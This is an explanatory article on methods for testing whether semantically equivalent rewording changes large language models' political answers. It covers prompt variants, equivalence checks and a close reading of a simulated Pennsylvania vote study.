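# Testing whether neutral rewording changes a language model's political outputs

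## What the test is and what it assumes

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Researchers who want to know whether such a model leans left or right usually give it political statements and record whether it agrees. The result can depend on the wording. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to answer yes or no to the statement "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures." It answered no. When they replaced "innocent individuals" with "a person who has not committed any crime" and "have no need to fear" with "does not need to be anxious about", it answered yes.

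To run the test, a researcher writes several versions of a prompt that should all mean the same thing, gives each to the model, and checks whether the answer changes. Each version is a *variant*. The position expressed in an output is its *stance*, and a change between agreeing and disagreeing from one variant to another is a *flip*. Anyone who calls a model left-leaning based on a single wording needs to know whether an equally good wording would have led to a different conclusion.

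### The parts of a prompt

The *prompt* is all the text that a model receives before it answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) builds its prompts from up to four parts: an opening question ("What is your opinion on the following proposition"), the proposition itself ("The rich are too highly taxed"), a list of possible answers and, in some runs, a final instruction to pick one. The proposition is the *item*, and the wording that stays the same around every item is the *template*. A prompt that instructs the model to pick a listed answer sets a *forced choice*.

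Many prompts also include *context*, background text that comes before the question. In a simulated vote in Pennsylvania, researchers reworded the context, which was a briefing on the candidates. Haller and colleagues provided context in other runs by placing sixty questions and a Swiss politician's answers before their target question.

A researcher can reword any of these parts. Rewording one item affects one answer, while rewording the template affects every answer in the questionnaire. If a new template shifts answers even slightly in one direction, those shifts can add up in the total score, whereas the effects of separately reworded items might cancel out.

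### What the model is asked to produce

In most studies, the model answers a questionnaire by picking an option or a number, and the researcher scores the answers. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this with GPT-5.2 and four other models. They sent each statement in a separate call so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

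Other studies collect votes from models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) counts how often rephrasing the voting prompt changes a model's vote for or against a parliamentary motion. Researchers can also have a model choose a candidate while playing a *simulated voter*, a person with a given demographic profile.

Free-text answers are closer to how people use these systems, but they are harder to score. *POW* (2025) had 27 models write an essay on each proposition of a questionnaire, and an assessor then rated each essay's stance. The assessor may also be inconsistent, so its ratings were checked against the researchers' own judgments of 248 essays. Some designs combine formats. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) gives the model posts by politicians and asks five direct questions about each one, such as whether it agrees with the post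 and whether it supports it, then has the model write a reply or a comment.

### The Political Compass Test and voting advice applications

The essays in *POW*, and much of this literature, are based on the Political Compass Test, a quiz on a public website. Its 62 one-sentence propositions cover topics from the economy to religion and sex, and include "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "All authority should be questioned". The possible answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Levy Yeyati and colleagues count 18 items toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social one, which accounts for 61 of the 62.

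Because the quiz has no neutral option, a model that would otherwise set out both sides has to choose one. If it is close to evenly split, a small effect of wording shows up as a switch from one side to the other. Critics have also said that the quiz is biased and has little theoretical basis. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge these criticisms but use the quiz because so many other studies do and because they think many alternative tests are even less well grounded.

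The main alternative is to use statements from voting advice applications, which help voters find out before an election which parties share their views. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 statements from the applications of seven European countries, each with a questionnaire of 20 to 60 items. The statements concern practical policy, such as whether event organizers may ask for a vaccination certificate at the door. Parties or candidates have answered the same statements, so a researcher can compare a model's answers with theirs instead of relying on a quiz designer's view of which answers count as left. The statement about state security comes from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application.

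Policy statements are probably also easier to reword than a saying like "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth", another Political Compass item, which seems hard to paraphrase faithfully.

### Reliability, validity and robustness

Suppose a model answers no to every statement. The measurement is perfectly *reliable*, meaning it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, because rewording never changes the model's answer. But it lacks *validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it measures. The answers don't depend on the content of the statements, so they tell us nothing about the model's political position. The model also isn't *robust*. A robust model keeps the right behaviour under changes that should not matter and still responds to those that should, but this model would answer no even after someone added a "not" to the statement.

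Something close to this does happen. Haller and colleagues gave the sixty answered questions to the base version of OLMo 7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and had it predict the next answer. It predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases.

Rewording tests measure reliability. Ceron and colleagues take that term from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and call a model reliable if it gives consistent answers however the researcher words the prompt. Establishing validity requires other evidence, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat their scores only as measured placements, without inferring that the models hold stable, human-like political preferences.

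### The argument and its premises

If two prompts mean the same thing but the model's output differs, the output does not depend on meaning alone. More precisely, let $m(p)$ be the meaning of a prompt $p$, and $P(y \mid p)$ the probability that the model answers $y$ given that prompt. If the output depended only on meaning, then $m(p_1) = m(p_2)$ would guarantee $P(y \mid p_1) = P(y \mid p_2)$ for every answer $y$. One pair of prompts with equal meaning and unequal probabilities refutes this, but no number of matching pairs proves it, because a model that always answers "no" would match on every pair whatever the prompts meant.

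The inference is valid, so a critic has to go after the premises:

1. Equivalence: the variants mean the same.
2. Noise: the difference in output is larger than the differences that appear when exactly the same prompt runs again.
3. Norm: the output ought to depend on meaning alone.

The claim that wording changed a model's output requires only that the prompts mean the same thing and that the difference is larger than random variation would explain. Calling the change a fault also requires the norm that a model should answer equivalent prompts the same way. Published studies do not always separate these two claims.

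It is hard to reword a statement without changing its meaning. Haller and colleagues claim only that their two wordings have "roughly the same meaning", and a strict reader could object even to that, since a person innocent of one charge may have committed another crime. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) tried to avoid such differences by changing only a statement's grammar. One of their rewrites begins "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", which to many readers hints that organizers should not request anything else. The researchers checked all their rewrites by hand but concede that small changes in meaning may remain.

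The premise fails for politically loaded vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped contested terms favoured by one side of a dispute for those favoured by the other, and found a significant shift in stance in all 20 combinations of model and answer format. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to loaded wording, and explicitly not to neutral substitution. That seems right, because a model that reacts to a slanted term is reacting to something the term conveys. A study that included such pairs among its neutral variants would overstate the instability.

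The noise premise matters because a language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce "agree" on one run and "disagree" on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model takes the most probable word every time. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero so that any changed answer would come from the prompt. Huang and colleagues instead measured the randomness by running each prompt 30 times and comparing the spread within a prompt to the spread between wordings. Setting the temperature to zero needs fewer runs but hides the size of a shift, because the answer flips whether the probability of "agree" falls from 51 to 49 per cent or from 95 to 5.

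The norm is easy to defend for questions of fact, where a reworded question still has the same correct answer. Political opinions have no correct answer to check against, so Kamal and colleagues ask only whether a model keeps its own answer, whatever that is. They also point out that a model may take the wording or the order of the options as evidence about how it should respond. Question wording affects people's answers too, and Röttger and colleagues cite survey research on this from the 1970s onward. Huang and colleagues defend the norm, which they call *semantic invariance*, for tasks that depend on meaning, such as judging a policy. They argue that the decision should stay the same if the meaning does. This is a reasonable requirement for the stance, but it would be odd to apply it to everything else in the output, since an essay can change its tone and examples with the phrasing of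 the request and still defend the same position.

### From facts to politics

Researchers used the test on factual knowledge before it became common in political evaluation. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) compiled 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. A consistent model should give the same network after "*Homeland* premiered on" as after "*Homeland* originally aired on". The most consistent model they tested, BERT-large, gave matching answers for about 61 per cent of pattern pairs. For comparison, a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation was 100 per cent consistent and right about 23 per cent of the time.

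Researchers studying the politics of language models were slow to take this up. In February 2024, Röttger and colleagues searched three scholarly databases for work that gave the Political Compass Test to language models and found 12 studies. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and only five also tested other models. Eight did not report settings such as temperature, and six of those eight had very probably run each prompt once with the randomness left on, so a second run might have given a different score without any rewording.

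Only three of the 12 did more to test robustness than repeat the same prompts. Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few altered questionnaires once each, including a more formal one, a negated one and a Spanish one. The model stayed on the libertarian left but scored much closer to the centre on the negated version. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the order of the propositions 100 times and found substantial variation. Feng and colleagues, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), tested wording most extensively. They wrote six additional templates, ran the propositions through six paraphrasing tools, and found that stability differed from model to model.

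On a strict reading, only two of the 12 studies had run the test described here, because shuffling is not rewording. A February 2024 study by David Rozado arguably partly qualifies. It drew the opening and closing of each prompt at random from 18 and 28 wordings, so the wording varied across the results, but it did not measure the effect of that variation. Röttger and colleagues list this in their appendix but do not include the study in their count of three. They concluded that no earlier study had established robustness to changes in the prompt. In their own experiments, small changes to the prompt template changed the models' positions.

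Practice has changed since early 2024. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran every combination of model and language four times and added paraphrased questionnaires in English, Spanish and French, as well as new Spanish and French translations. Kamal and colleagues applied seven kinds of prompt change to three opinion questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test, and to three sets of questions with correct answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) first examines how stable a model's Political Compass coordinates are, then where they place the model.

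## Writing variants and checking that they mean the same

The variants in a rewording test have to keep the original prompt's meaning but differ clearly from its wording, because an unchanged answer to a near-copy shows very little. Before writing them, a researcher has to choose which part of the prompt to reword, since that choice limits what a changed answer can show.

### Choosing what to vary

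Rewording an item tests whether the answer to that statement depends on its phrasing. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also used rewording to check comparisons between languages. They compared models' answers in English, Spanish and French, but translating a questionnaire changes its phrasing as well as its language. They therefore reworded the statements within each language to estimate how much phrasing alone could change the answers. One apparent effect of language disappeared under the new wording.

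Rewording only the template around a proposition leaves the political content unchanged, which makes equivalence easier to defend. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question with minimal changes, such as "view" for "opinion", and kept the rest of the prompt constant, so the wording of the proposition can't explain any change in the answers. Template variants can still differ slightly in meaning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used eleven openings based on this set, among them "Give your verdict on the following proposition", "How do you feel about the following proposition" and "Please, pick one of the following choices". The first of these asks for a judgment, the second for a feeling, and the third only for a choice. The researchers then machine-translated the openings for tests in 14 languages. Some of the translations may well use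 the same word for "view" and "opinion", which would make two of the variants identical.

A researcher can also reword the context. *PoliticsBench* (2026) has models play roles in political scenarios, and it used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each scenario while keeping the actors, stakes and decisions the same. Scenarios are longer than items, so there are more places where a rewrite can add or lose something. It helps to list in advance what must stay the same, as *PoliticsBench* did.

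The last option is to change how the prompt presents the possible answers. Ceron and colleagues reversed the order of the labels, so that "favorable or detrimental" became "detrimental or favorable", which doesn't change the meaning. They also used different labels in different templates, asking in one whether the model agrees with a statement and in another whether the opinion in it is "beneficial" or "harmful". Those are different questions, since someone can support a policy because it is fair and still expect it to do some harm.

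If a variant both rewords an item and reverses its options, nobody can tell which change affected the answer. Kamal and colleagues therefore separate seven kinds of change and group them by the source of instability each one tests.

| Category | Change to the prompt | Source of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewrite the instruction, keeping the task the same | Semantic framing |
| Lexical substitution | Replace some words with near-synonyms | Semantic framing |
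| Logical equivalent | Put the instruction in a logically equivalent form | Semantic framing |
| Spelling noise | Add small spelling mistakes that leave the item readable | Semantic framing |
| Format variation | Change the spacing, capitals, separators or layout | Surface form |
| Label substitution | Replace A, B, C and D with numbers, Roman numerals or symbols | Answer presentation |
| Option shuffling | Reverse, rotate or swap the options | Answer presentation |

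In the last two categories, the researcher has to translate each answer back before comparing. If "1" has replaced "A", an answer of "1" is equivalent to an answer of "A" to the original question.

Studies differ in what they mean by "paraphrase." Kamal and colleagues use it for rewriting the instruction, while Ceron and colleagues use it for rewriting the political statement. Their paraphrase results are therefore not directly comparable, because Kamal and colleagues measure sensitivity to the template and Ceron and colleagues measure sensitivity to the item.

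### Ways of writing variants

Writing variants by hand gives the researcher control over every word, but it doesn't guarantee that the variants mean the same. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 questions in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy ones, which made 135 prompts. They give "What is more important, honesty or politeness?" and "In your opinion, should one prioritize being polite over being honest?" as an example of how their variations differ in structure. The first question asks the model to choose between two values, while the second proposes one of them and invites a yes or no, so a model that tends to say yes would favour politeness. Two of their other styles add an instruction, either assigning the model a role or telling it to reason step by step, so a changed answer in those styles can't be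 attributed to rewording alone.

Writing variants by hand also becomes impractical for large question sets. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 questions. The model refused 31, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety training, and the researchers left those out. So few omissions hardly matter in a set that large, but losing three of the 62 questions in the Political Compass Test might, because the refused items would probably be the most inflammatory ones.

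Early political studies relied on dedicated paraphrasing software. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* used three language models trained to paraphrase and three online services such as QuillBot. Newer general-purpose models can follow instructions, so researchers can restrict what they change. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models to replace only the prepositions in 120 short scenes from a test for social stereotypes. They gave up on Mistral 7B because it kept adding synonyms despite the instructions. DeepSeek left 23 of the scenes unchanged and ChatGPT left 5. Human annotators accepted 82 per cent of the scenes DeepSeek changed and 89 per cent of those ChatGPT changed.

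So even a very narrow edit went wrong more than one time in ten. Counting the unchanged scenes as variants would also make the tested model look more stable than it is, because it would receive the same prompt twice and give matching answers.

Replacing words with synonyms can destroy fixed terms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B do this in three sets of questions that have correct answers. Although they told it to preserve technical vocabulary, in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow it changed the option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of anything. Across 23 models, accuracy on the general-knowledge questions fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points after the substitutions, and damaged terms may account for part of that. Substitution can damage political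 terms in the same way. For example, changing "minimum wage" to "lowest pay" removes the reference to a legal rule.

Kostić and colleagues also required the model to list every word it replaced. This is worth copying because a reviewer can scan the list for damaged terms much faster than they can compare whole texts.

Grammatical rewriting keeps the vocabulary and changes the construction. Kostić and colleagues first ran each sentence through a parser, a program that identifies the subject, object and other parts of a sentence. They attempted a rewrite only if the sentence met fixed conditions. For example, they tried to make an active sentence passive only if it had a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". Llama then wrote the new sentence. Rules like these prevent impossible rewrites, but a sentence that meets all of them can still be turned into one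 that nobody would say.

### One policy statement in seven forms

Huang and colleagues applied grammatical rewriting to political statements. They used four constructions that should keep the meaning:

- The passive makes the object of the sentence its subject.
- An *it-cleft* splits the sentence in two to highlight one part, in the form "It is X that ...".
- A *wh-cleft* does the same in the form "What ... is X".
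- A *support-verb construction* replaces a verb with a more general verb and a noun, so that "request" becomes "make a request for".

They compared these with two forms that should reverse the meaning. The table shows every form of one statement and how many statements have each form. It omits the words "upon entry" from the end of every version.

| Form | Wording | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate" | 239 |
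| Passive | "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events" | 194 |
| It-cleft | "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request" | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | "What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate" | 238 |
| Support verb | "Organizers of events should be able to make a request for a vaccination certificate" | 122 |
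| Negation | "Organizers of events should not be able to request a vaccination certificate" | 239 |
| Opposite | "Organizers of events should be unable to request a vaccination certificate" | 239 |

A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the four meaning-preserving forms from examples and a list of strict rules. All four had to keep names, numbers, negations, words like "should", and the scope of words like "all". A passive also had to keep whoever performs the action, using "by". A cleft had to copy the highlighted part, preferably the object, word for word from the original. The model could also mark a rewrite as inapplicable.

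Their own examples show how hard the rules are to satisfy. One rule for clefts requires "a" to stay "a", yet the it-cleft changes "a vaccination certificate" to "the vaccination certificate". The wh-cleft adds "the" before "organizers", although the rules require a plural without an article to stay that way. The passive drops the article altogether and says that the certificate should be "able" to do something, which few English speakers would write. The support-verb version reads naturally and stays closest to the original, though "make a request for" perhaps sounds a little more tentative than "request".

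If a model answers the awkward passive version differently, the cause could be either the passive construction or the awkwardness, and this comparison can't show which.

Many statements also don't allow every form. "Voting age for elections should be 16", from a Hungarian questionnaire, can't be made passive because it has no object. Only 122 statements have a support-verb form, so the average for that form covers about half of the set, while the average for wh-clefts covers nearly all of it. If models answer more consistently on those 122, support-verb rewrites will seem to have little effect because of the statements they cover rather than their grammar. Comparing the forms only on statements that have all of them would remove this problem.

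### How Ceron and colleagues built ProbVAA

The original statements, negations and opposites in the table come from *ProbVAA*, the dataset that Ceron and colleagues made from European voting advice applications. Switzerland contributes the most statements, 60 of the 239, and Poland the fewest, 20. The Swiss application asks questions, so the researchers turned each one into a statement, changing "Should cannabis use be legalized?" to "Cannabis use should be legalized."

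ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of every statement in its original language and three in English. Native speakers then read a sample of 60 original-language paraphrases, covering 20 statements, and confirmed that the meaning and grammar were right. This check is fairly limited because the study used 717 English paraphrases and the models answered only in English, so the sample provides little direct evidence about the sentences the models received.

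Native speakers wrote the reversals by hand. To make a negation, they added a word such as "not". To make a semantic opposite, they avoided negation words and tried changing the main verb first, then the key adjective, and then whatever else would invert the meaning with the fewest edits. Three Hungarian questions had no workable opposite, so the researchers dropped them. DeepL translated everything into English, and the native speakers checked a sample of 20 statements with their translations. Each statement ended up with six versions, for a total of 1,434 in English.

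The negations and opposites are *meaning-reversing controls*. A model that responds to an item's meaning should switch its answer when that meaning is reversed. Unlike paraphrases, these controls can reveal that a model gives every statement the same answer.

A reversal is an imperfect control, because a person can coherently reject both versions. Someone who wants certificates at large indoor concerts but not at village fairs could disagree both that organizers should be able to request one and that they should not be able to.

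### Checking equivalence

#### Human judges

People can notice an odd phrase or a slanted word and say what is wrong with it. Chataigner and colleagues had annotators label each faulty rewrite as making an unrequested change, losing some meaning or sounding unnatural. These labels are more useful than a yes or no because an unnatural sentence and a changed meaning need different repairs.

Judges are expensive, which pushes researchers towards small samples, and their own politics can bias their judgments. A judge who already holds an assumption may not notice when a variant introduces it. Recruiting judges who disagree about the policy would help.

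Researchers can also have people answer the variants and see whether their answers hold. Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 statements, each with one paraphrase, its negation and its opposite. They used *Cohen's kappa* to measure agreement between answers to the original statements and to the variants. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when answers tend to reverse. The students scored 0.90 on paraphrases, so they mostly treated them as the same statement. They scored −0.69 on negations and −0.65 on opposites. Even people do not always reverse their answers, so a test that requires a model to do so every time is too strict. But the group was small, and only one of the six gave English as a mother tongue, so some of the inconsistency may come from reading in a second language.

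This method misses a change in meaning when the answer stays the same, for instance when somebody opposes both a 1 per cent tax and a 2 per cent tax.

#### Mutual entailment

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. Entailment in only one direction does not guarantee this. For example, "Cannabis use and sale should be legalized" entails "Cannabis use should be legalized", but the second does not entail the first.

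Programs exist that estimate the probability of entailment, and researchers can use them as a filter. If $e(a, b)$ is the estimated probability that $a$ entails $b$, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) keeps a variant $v$ of an original $o$ only if

$$e(o, v) > 0.75 \quad \text{and} \quad e(v, o) > 0.75.$$

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) also requires entailment in both directions, because a model asked for a paraphrase may not produce an equivalent one.

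Entailment scores fall sharply when one text contains more detail than the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 factual questions. In one pair, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one is a full sentence that also gives the year he published *The Origin of Species*. The average entailment score across both directions was only 0.291. The paper counts this as a failure because it aims to recognise answers that convey the same fact. For a rewording test, a low score is arguably correct, since details such as the year are added content. But a researcher cannot tell from the score alone whether a rejected variant contradicts the original or merely adds detail.

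An entailment check also accepts some variants it should reject. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, so a statement about one entails the same statement about the other, even though opponents of the tax prefer the second name. Clefts can pass for a similar reason, since they change the emphasis but not the basic claim. Strictly, the check doesn't apply to templates such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", because they are neither true nor false and so can't entail anything.

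#### A model as judge

A language model can compare two prompts on any criterion the researcher can describe. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to check whether a variant could replace the original, with the same assumptions, possible answers and sentiment. This check covers slanted terms and hidden assumptions, which entailment tests miss. GPT-4.1-mini writes the variants, so no model checks its own output. However, all three models come from OpenAI and may miss the same problems.

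Sotic and Kamps had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 5 how well their rewritten questions kept the original intent and meaning. The averages ranged from 4.3 for the jargon-heavy style to 5.0 for the aggressive one. Because the aggressive style is defined by its forceful language, its perfect score suggests that GPT-4.1 ignored tone, which may matter little for factual questions but more for political ones. An average for a whole style can also hide individual questions whose meaning changed. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings show only how that model perceived the prompts. A high rating is therefore no evidence against differences in meaning that GPT-4.1 fails to detect.

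#### Embedding similarity

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with related content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The calculation is cheap, so a researcher can run it on thousands of pairs.

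A high score shows little more than that two texts are about the same thing. Chataigner and colleagues computed two scores of this general kind for their preposition rewrites, and the medians were about 0.99, even though one rewrite had changed "the family with young kids" to "the family for young kids". Changing one word barely affects a score for the whole text when nearly every other word stays the same.

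Negation is a worse problem, because adding "not" to a policy statement reverses its meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a negation of it. With most of the general-purpose embeddings, the paraphrase did not score much closer to the original than the negation did, as it should have. A researcher who accepts every variant above a similarity threshold could therefore accept statements that mean the opposite of the original.

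#### Testing and combining the checks

Before trusting an automatic check, a researcher can also run it on the meaning-reversing controls (the negations and opposites), which it should reject. If it accepts them, it is unsuitable for political statements, however well it performs on other text.

The checks miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them, for example by using entailment and a model judge to discard bad variants and then having people read the rest. But strict filtering can leave some questions without variants. After automatic checks, Chataigner and colleagues had preposition variants for 43 of their 60 questions when ChatGPT wrote them, and for only 30 when DeepSeek did. The remaining variants are also likely to be the ones closest to the original, which makes it easier for a model to give stable answers. Publishing the number of rejected variants, with some examples,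 lets readers judge how easy the test was.

### A checklist for a pair of variants

A person comparing two versions of an item can check the following points. Each example of failure is a possible rewrite of the vaccination statement, except the one about patents.

1. Do both make the same proposition, with the same people doing the same thing? "Organizers of events should be able to request proof of good health" replaces the certificate with something broader.
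2. Are scope and modality the same? *Modality* is the difference between what someone may, should or must do. "Organizers must request a certificate" turns a permission into a duty, and "organizers of large events" narrows the scope.
3. Do both contain the same facts? Adding "to prevent infections" supplies a reason to agree.
4. Do they have the same *presuppositions*, meaning the things a sentence takes for granted? One ProbVAA statement says that Covid-19 vaccines "are to continue to be protected by patents". Without "continue to", the sentence no longer implies that patents protect them now.
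5. Are the evaluative terms the same? "Demand" is harsher than "request", so that pair belongs in a separate test of loaded wording.
6. Are the two about equally long and equally natural? If only one version is clumsy, the clumsiness may be what changes the answer. Where a statement has no natural passive, it is better to leave the passive out than to force one.

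## Eight versions of one briefing in a simulated Pennsylvania vote

A briefing of several paragraphs makes dozens of claims, and an editor can drop one without noticing. In *FlockVote*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play voters in the 2024 US presidential election and gave these voters a briefing on the candidates. In Pennsylvania, support for Kamala Harris, the Democrat, ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 per cent across eight versions of that briefing. The researchers call the versions "semantically neutral" and the edits "trivial", but the eight versions, all printed in the paper, don't mean the same thing.

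### How the simulation works

Each simulated voter is a short profile listing a state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion. The researchers drew the profiles at random from US population and religion statistics. They drew state, race and sex together so that those combinations match the real population. They drew the other attributes separately, which produces some unlikely people, such as a woman of 75 or over with a production job in public administration.

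After the profile comes the briefing, which sets out where Donald Trump and Harris stand on the economy, immigration and abortion. The prompt then asks how likely this person is to vote for Trump, for Harris, or for neither, "ONLY based on the profile and the information provided above". One voter, a white Catholic man in construction aged 45 to 54, came out at 0.65 for Trump, 0.30 for Harris and 0.05 for neither. Zhou and colleagues write only that they aggregate these answers, which presumably means averaging them. If voter $i$ gives Harris the probability $p_i$, her support among $n$ voters is then

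$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

They mainly used Qwen-Max-2024-04-28, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reduce the risk of an American model's political bias. In their simulation of 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states, Trump won six states and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points. Trump actually won all seven. The researchers treat this close match as validation of the simulation. But Harris won Pennsylvania with the same model under five of the eight briefings they tested later, so the match depends on which briefing the simulated voters read.

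### Could chance explain the gap?

The researchers set the temperature to zero for the eight-briefing test, so running the same prompt again should change little. Any chance variation should therefore come mainly from which voters were sampled. They don't give a sample size for this test, but they say they settled on 300 voters per state for their follow-up experiments.

Assume, then, that they drew 300 voters independently for each briefing and that each voter answered once. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. It reaches that value only if half the voters are certain to choose Harris and the other half are certain not to. Even in this worst case, the standard error of the difference between two briefings is

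$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{300} + \frac{0.25}{300}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 22.4 points is about 5.5 times as large. With a normal approximation, a gap that size between two given briefings would arise by chance less than once in ten million tries. Eight briefings make 28 pairs, and picking the widest gap among them raises the figure to roughly one in a million.

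The real chance is probably much smaller. The three voters the researchers interviewed gave Harris 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65, far from the all-or-nothing answers assumed in the worst case. If the same 300 voters read every briefing, there are no differences between samples.

A test that Zhou and colleagues ran to choose a sample size casts some doubt on the assumption of simple random sampling. They drew ten populations at each of seven sizes. Harris averaged 40.2 per cent with 300 voters and 39.4 per cent with 2,000, but 49.6 per cent with ten voters. Small samples are noisier, but they shouldn't favour one candidate. If the answers were as moderate as the printed ones, the average of ten such draws should be much closer to 39 per cent. The discrepancy is unexplained, though it is less than half the gap between the briefings.

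So the briefings really did change the model's answers. Whether that counts as a wording effect depends on what the edits changed.

### What the eight versions contain

The full briefing opens with two sentences saying that the candidates' positions on several issues matter and that those positions follow. It then has one paragraph per candidate on each issue. Most paragraphs begin with background, such as the level of inflation, then describe the candidate's position and end by saying which voters might like it. The table shows how the researchers made each variant and what percentage of voters chose each candidate. The remaining voters chose neither.

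| Variant | Made from | Main changes | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full briefing | Drops the two-sentence introduction | 36.2 | 52.8 |
| 2 | Variant 1 | Drops background on inflation, border crossings, existing border policy and the Supreme Court's abortion ruling | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| 3 | Variant 2 | Drops the sentences on which voters each position might appeal to | 58.6 | 29.9 |
| 4 | Variant 3 | Drops Trump's promise to end inflation, his housing plans, a cut in interest rates and most of the abortion material | 53.8 | 33.8 |
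| 5 | Variant 1 | Shortens the background and drops Trump's promise to end inflation, his housing plans and the cut in interest rates | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| 6 | Variant 1 | Keeps Trump's housing plans but drops his energy plans and his statement on a national abortion ban; restores one introductory sentence | 44.4 | 43.1 |
| 7 | Full briefing | Drops Trump's energy and housing plans, his border wall and Harris's entire position on abortion | 37.2 | 52.1 |
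| 8 | Variant 7 | Drops the sentences on which voters each position might appeal to | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Variants 1 and 3 are at opposite ends of the range, 22.4 points apart. Every sentence in variant 3 also appears word for word in variant 1, so the gap comes from the sentences the researchers deleted rather than from rewording.

The researchers call the changes "minor rephrasing" in their text, but their chart caption correctly describes the prompts as having "varying levels of content richness". They may also have used "semantically neutral" to mean that the edits weren't supposed to favour either candidate, but a briefing can be fair to both candidates and still contain less information than another.

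### How much of the swing could be wording?

Harris's support is 13.2 points higher with variant 2 than with variant 1. Variant 1 states that inflation reached a 40-year high in 2022 and that border crossings hit record levels at the end of 2023. Harris was the sitting vice-president, so a voter could reasonably hold both against her. Variant 2 leaves out these facts and some that help her, including a rapid fall in inflation, so the voter is working from different facts. The comparison can't show which deletion mattered most.

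Going from variant 2 to variant 3 adds another 9.2 points to Harris's support. The deleted sentences contain no policy facts, so they are arguably closer to framing than to information, but they do give the model strong hints about how to vote. On immigration, voters worried about security read that "Trump appears particularly appealing". On the economy, the briefing recommends Harris to voters who believe that performance has "strongly recovered", which many people would not have believed in 2024. Deleting such sentences plausibly helps her. Deleting the same kind of sentence between variants 7 and 8 also raises her support, by 5.3 points.

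On the most generous reading, framing accounts for 9.2 of the 22.4 points, and the other 13.2 appeared when the briefing omitted facts. I would not call even the 9.2 points a wording effect, because sentences that give a reason to prefer one candidate fail any reasonable checklist for equivalence.

The remaining comparisons involve several deletions at once. Harris gets 12.6 points more with variant 5 than with variant 7, but the two differ on inflation, energy, the border wall and abortion. Abortion is an obvious possible cause. Under the heading for Harris's stance, variant 7 mentions the Supreme Court's ruling and continuing legislative challenges in the states, then adds that "this" may appeal to liberals, but it never states her position. When the researchers interviewed a simulated Black woman who worked in finance, she named Harris's support for abortion rights as the most influential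 information she had read. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what caused its answer, but that voter could hardly have been influenced by Harris's position if the briefing hadn't mentioned it.

Shortening alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Variant 7 is much shorter than variant 1, yet Harris's support differs by only one point.

The set includes a little real rewording. "He has also promised" becomes "Trump promised" in variant 7, and variant 6 drops "rapidly" from the claim about falling inflation, which arguably changes its meaning. These edits always accompany larger deletions, so no comparison isolates their effect. Removing the introduction comes closest to an edit that leaves the content unchanged, but its effect is unknown because the chart has no result for the full briefing.

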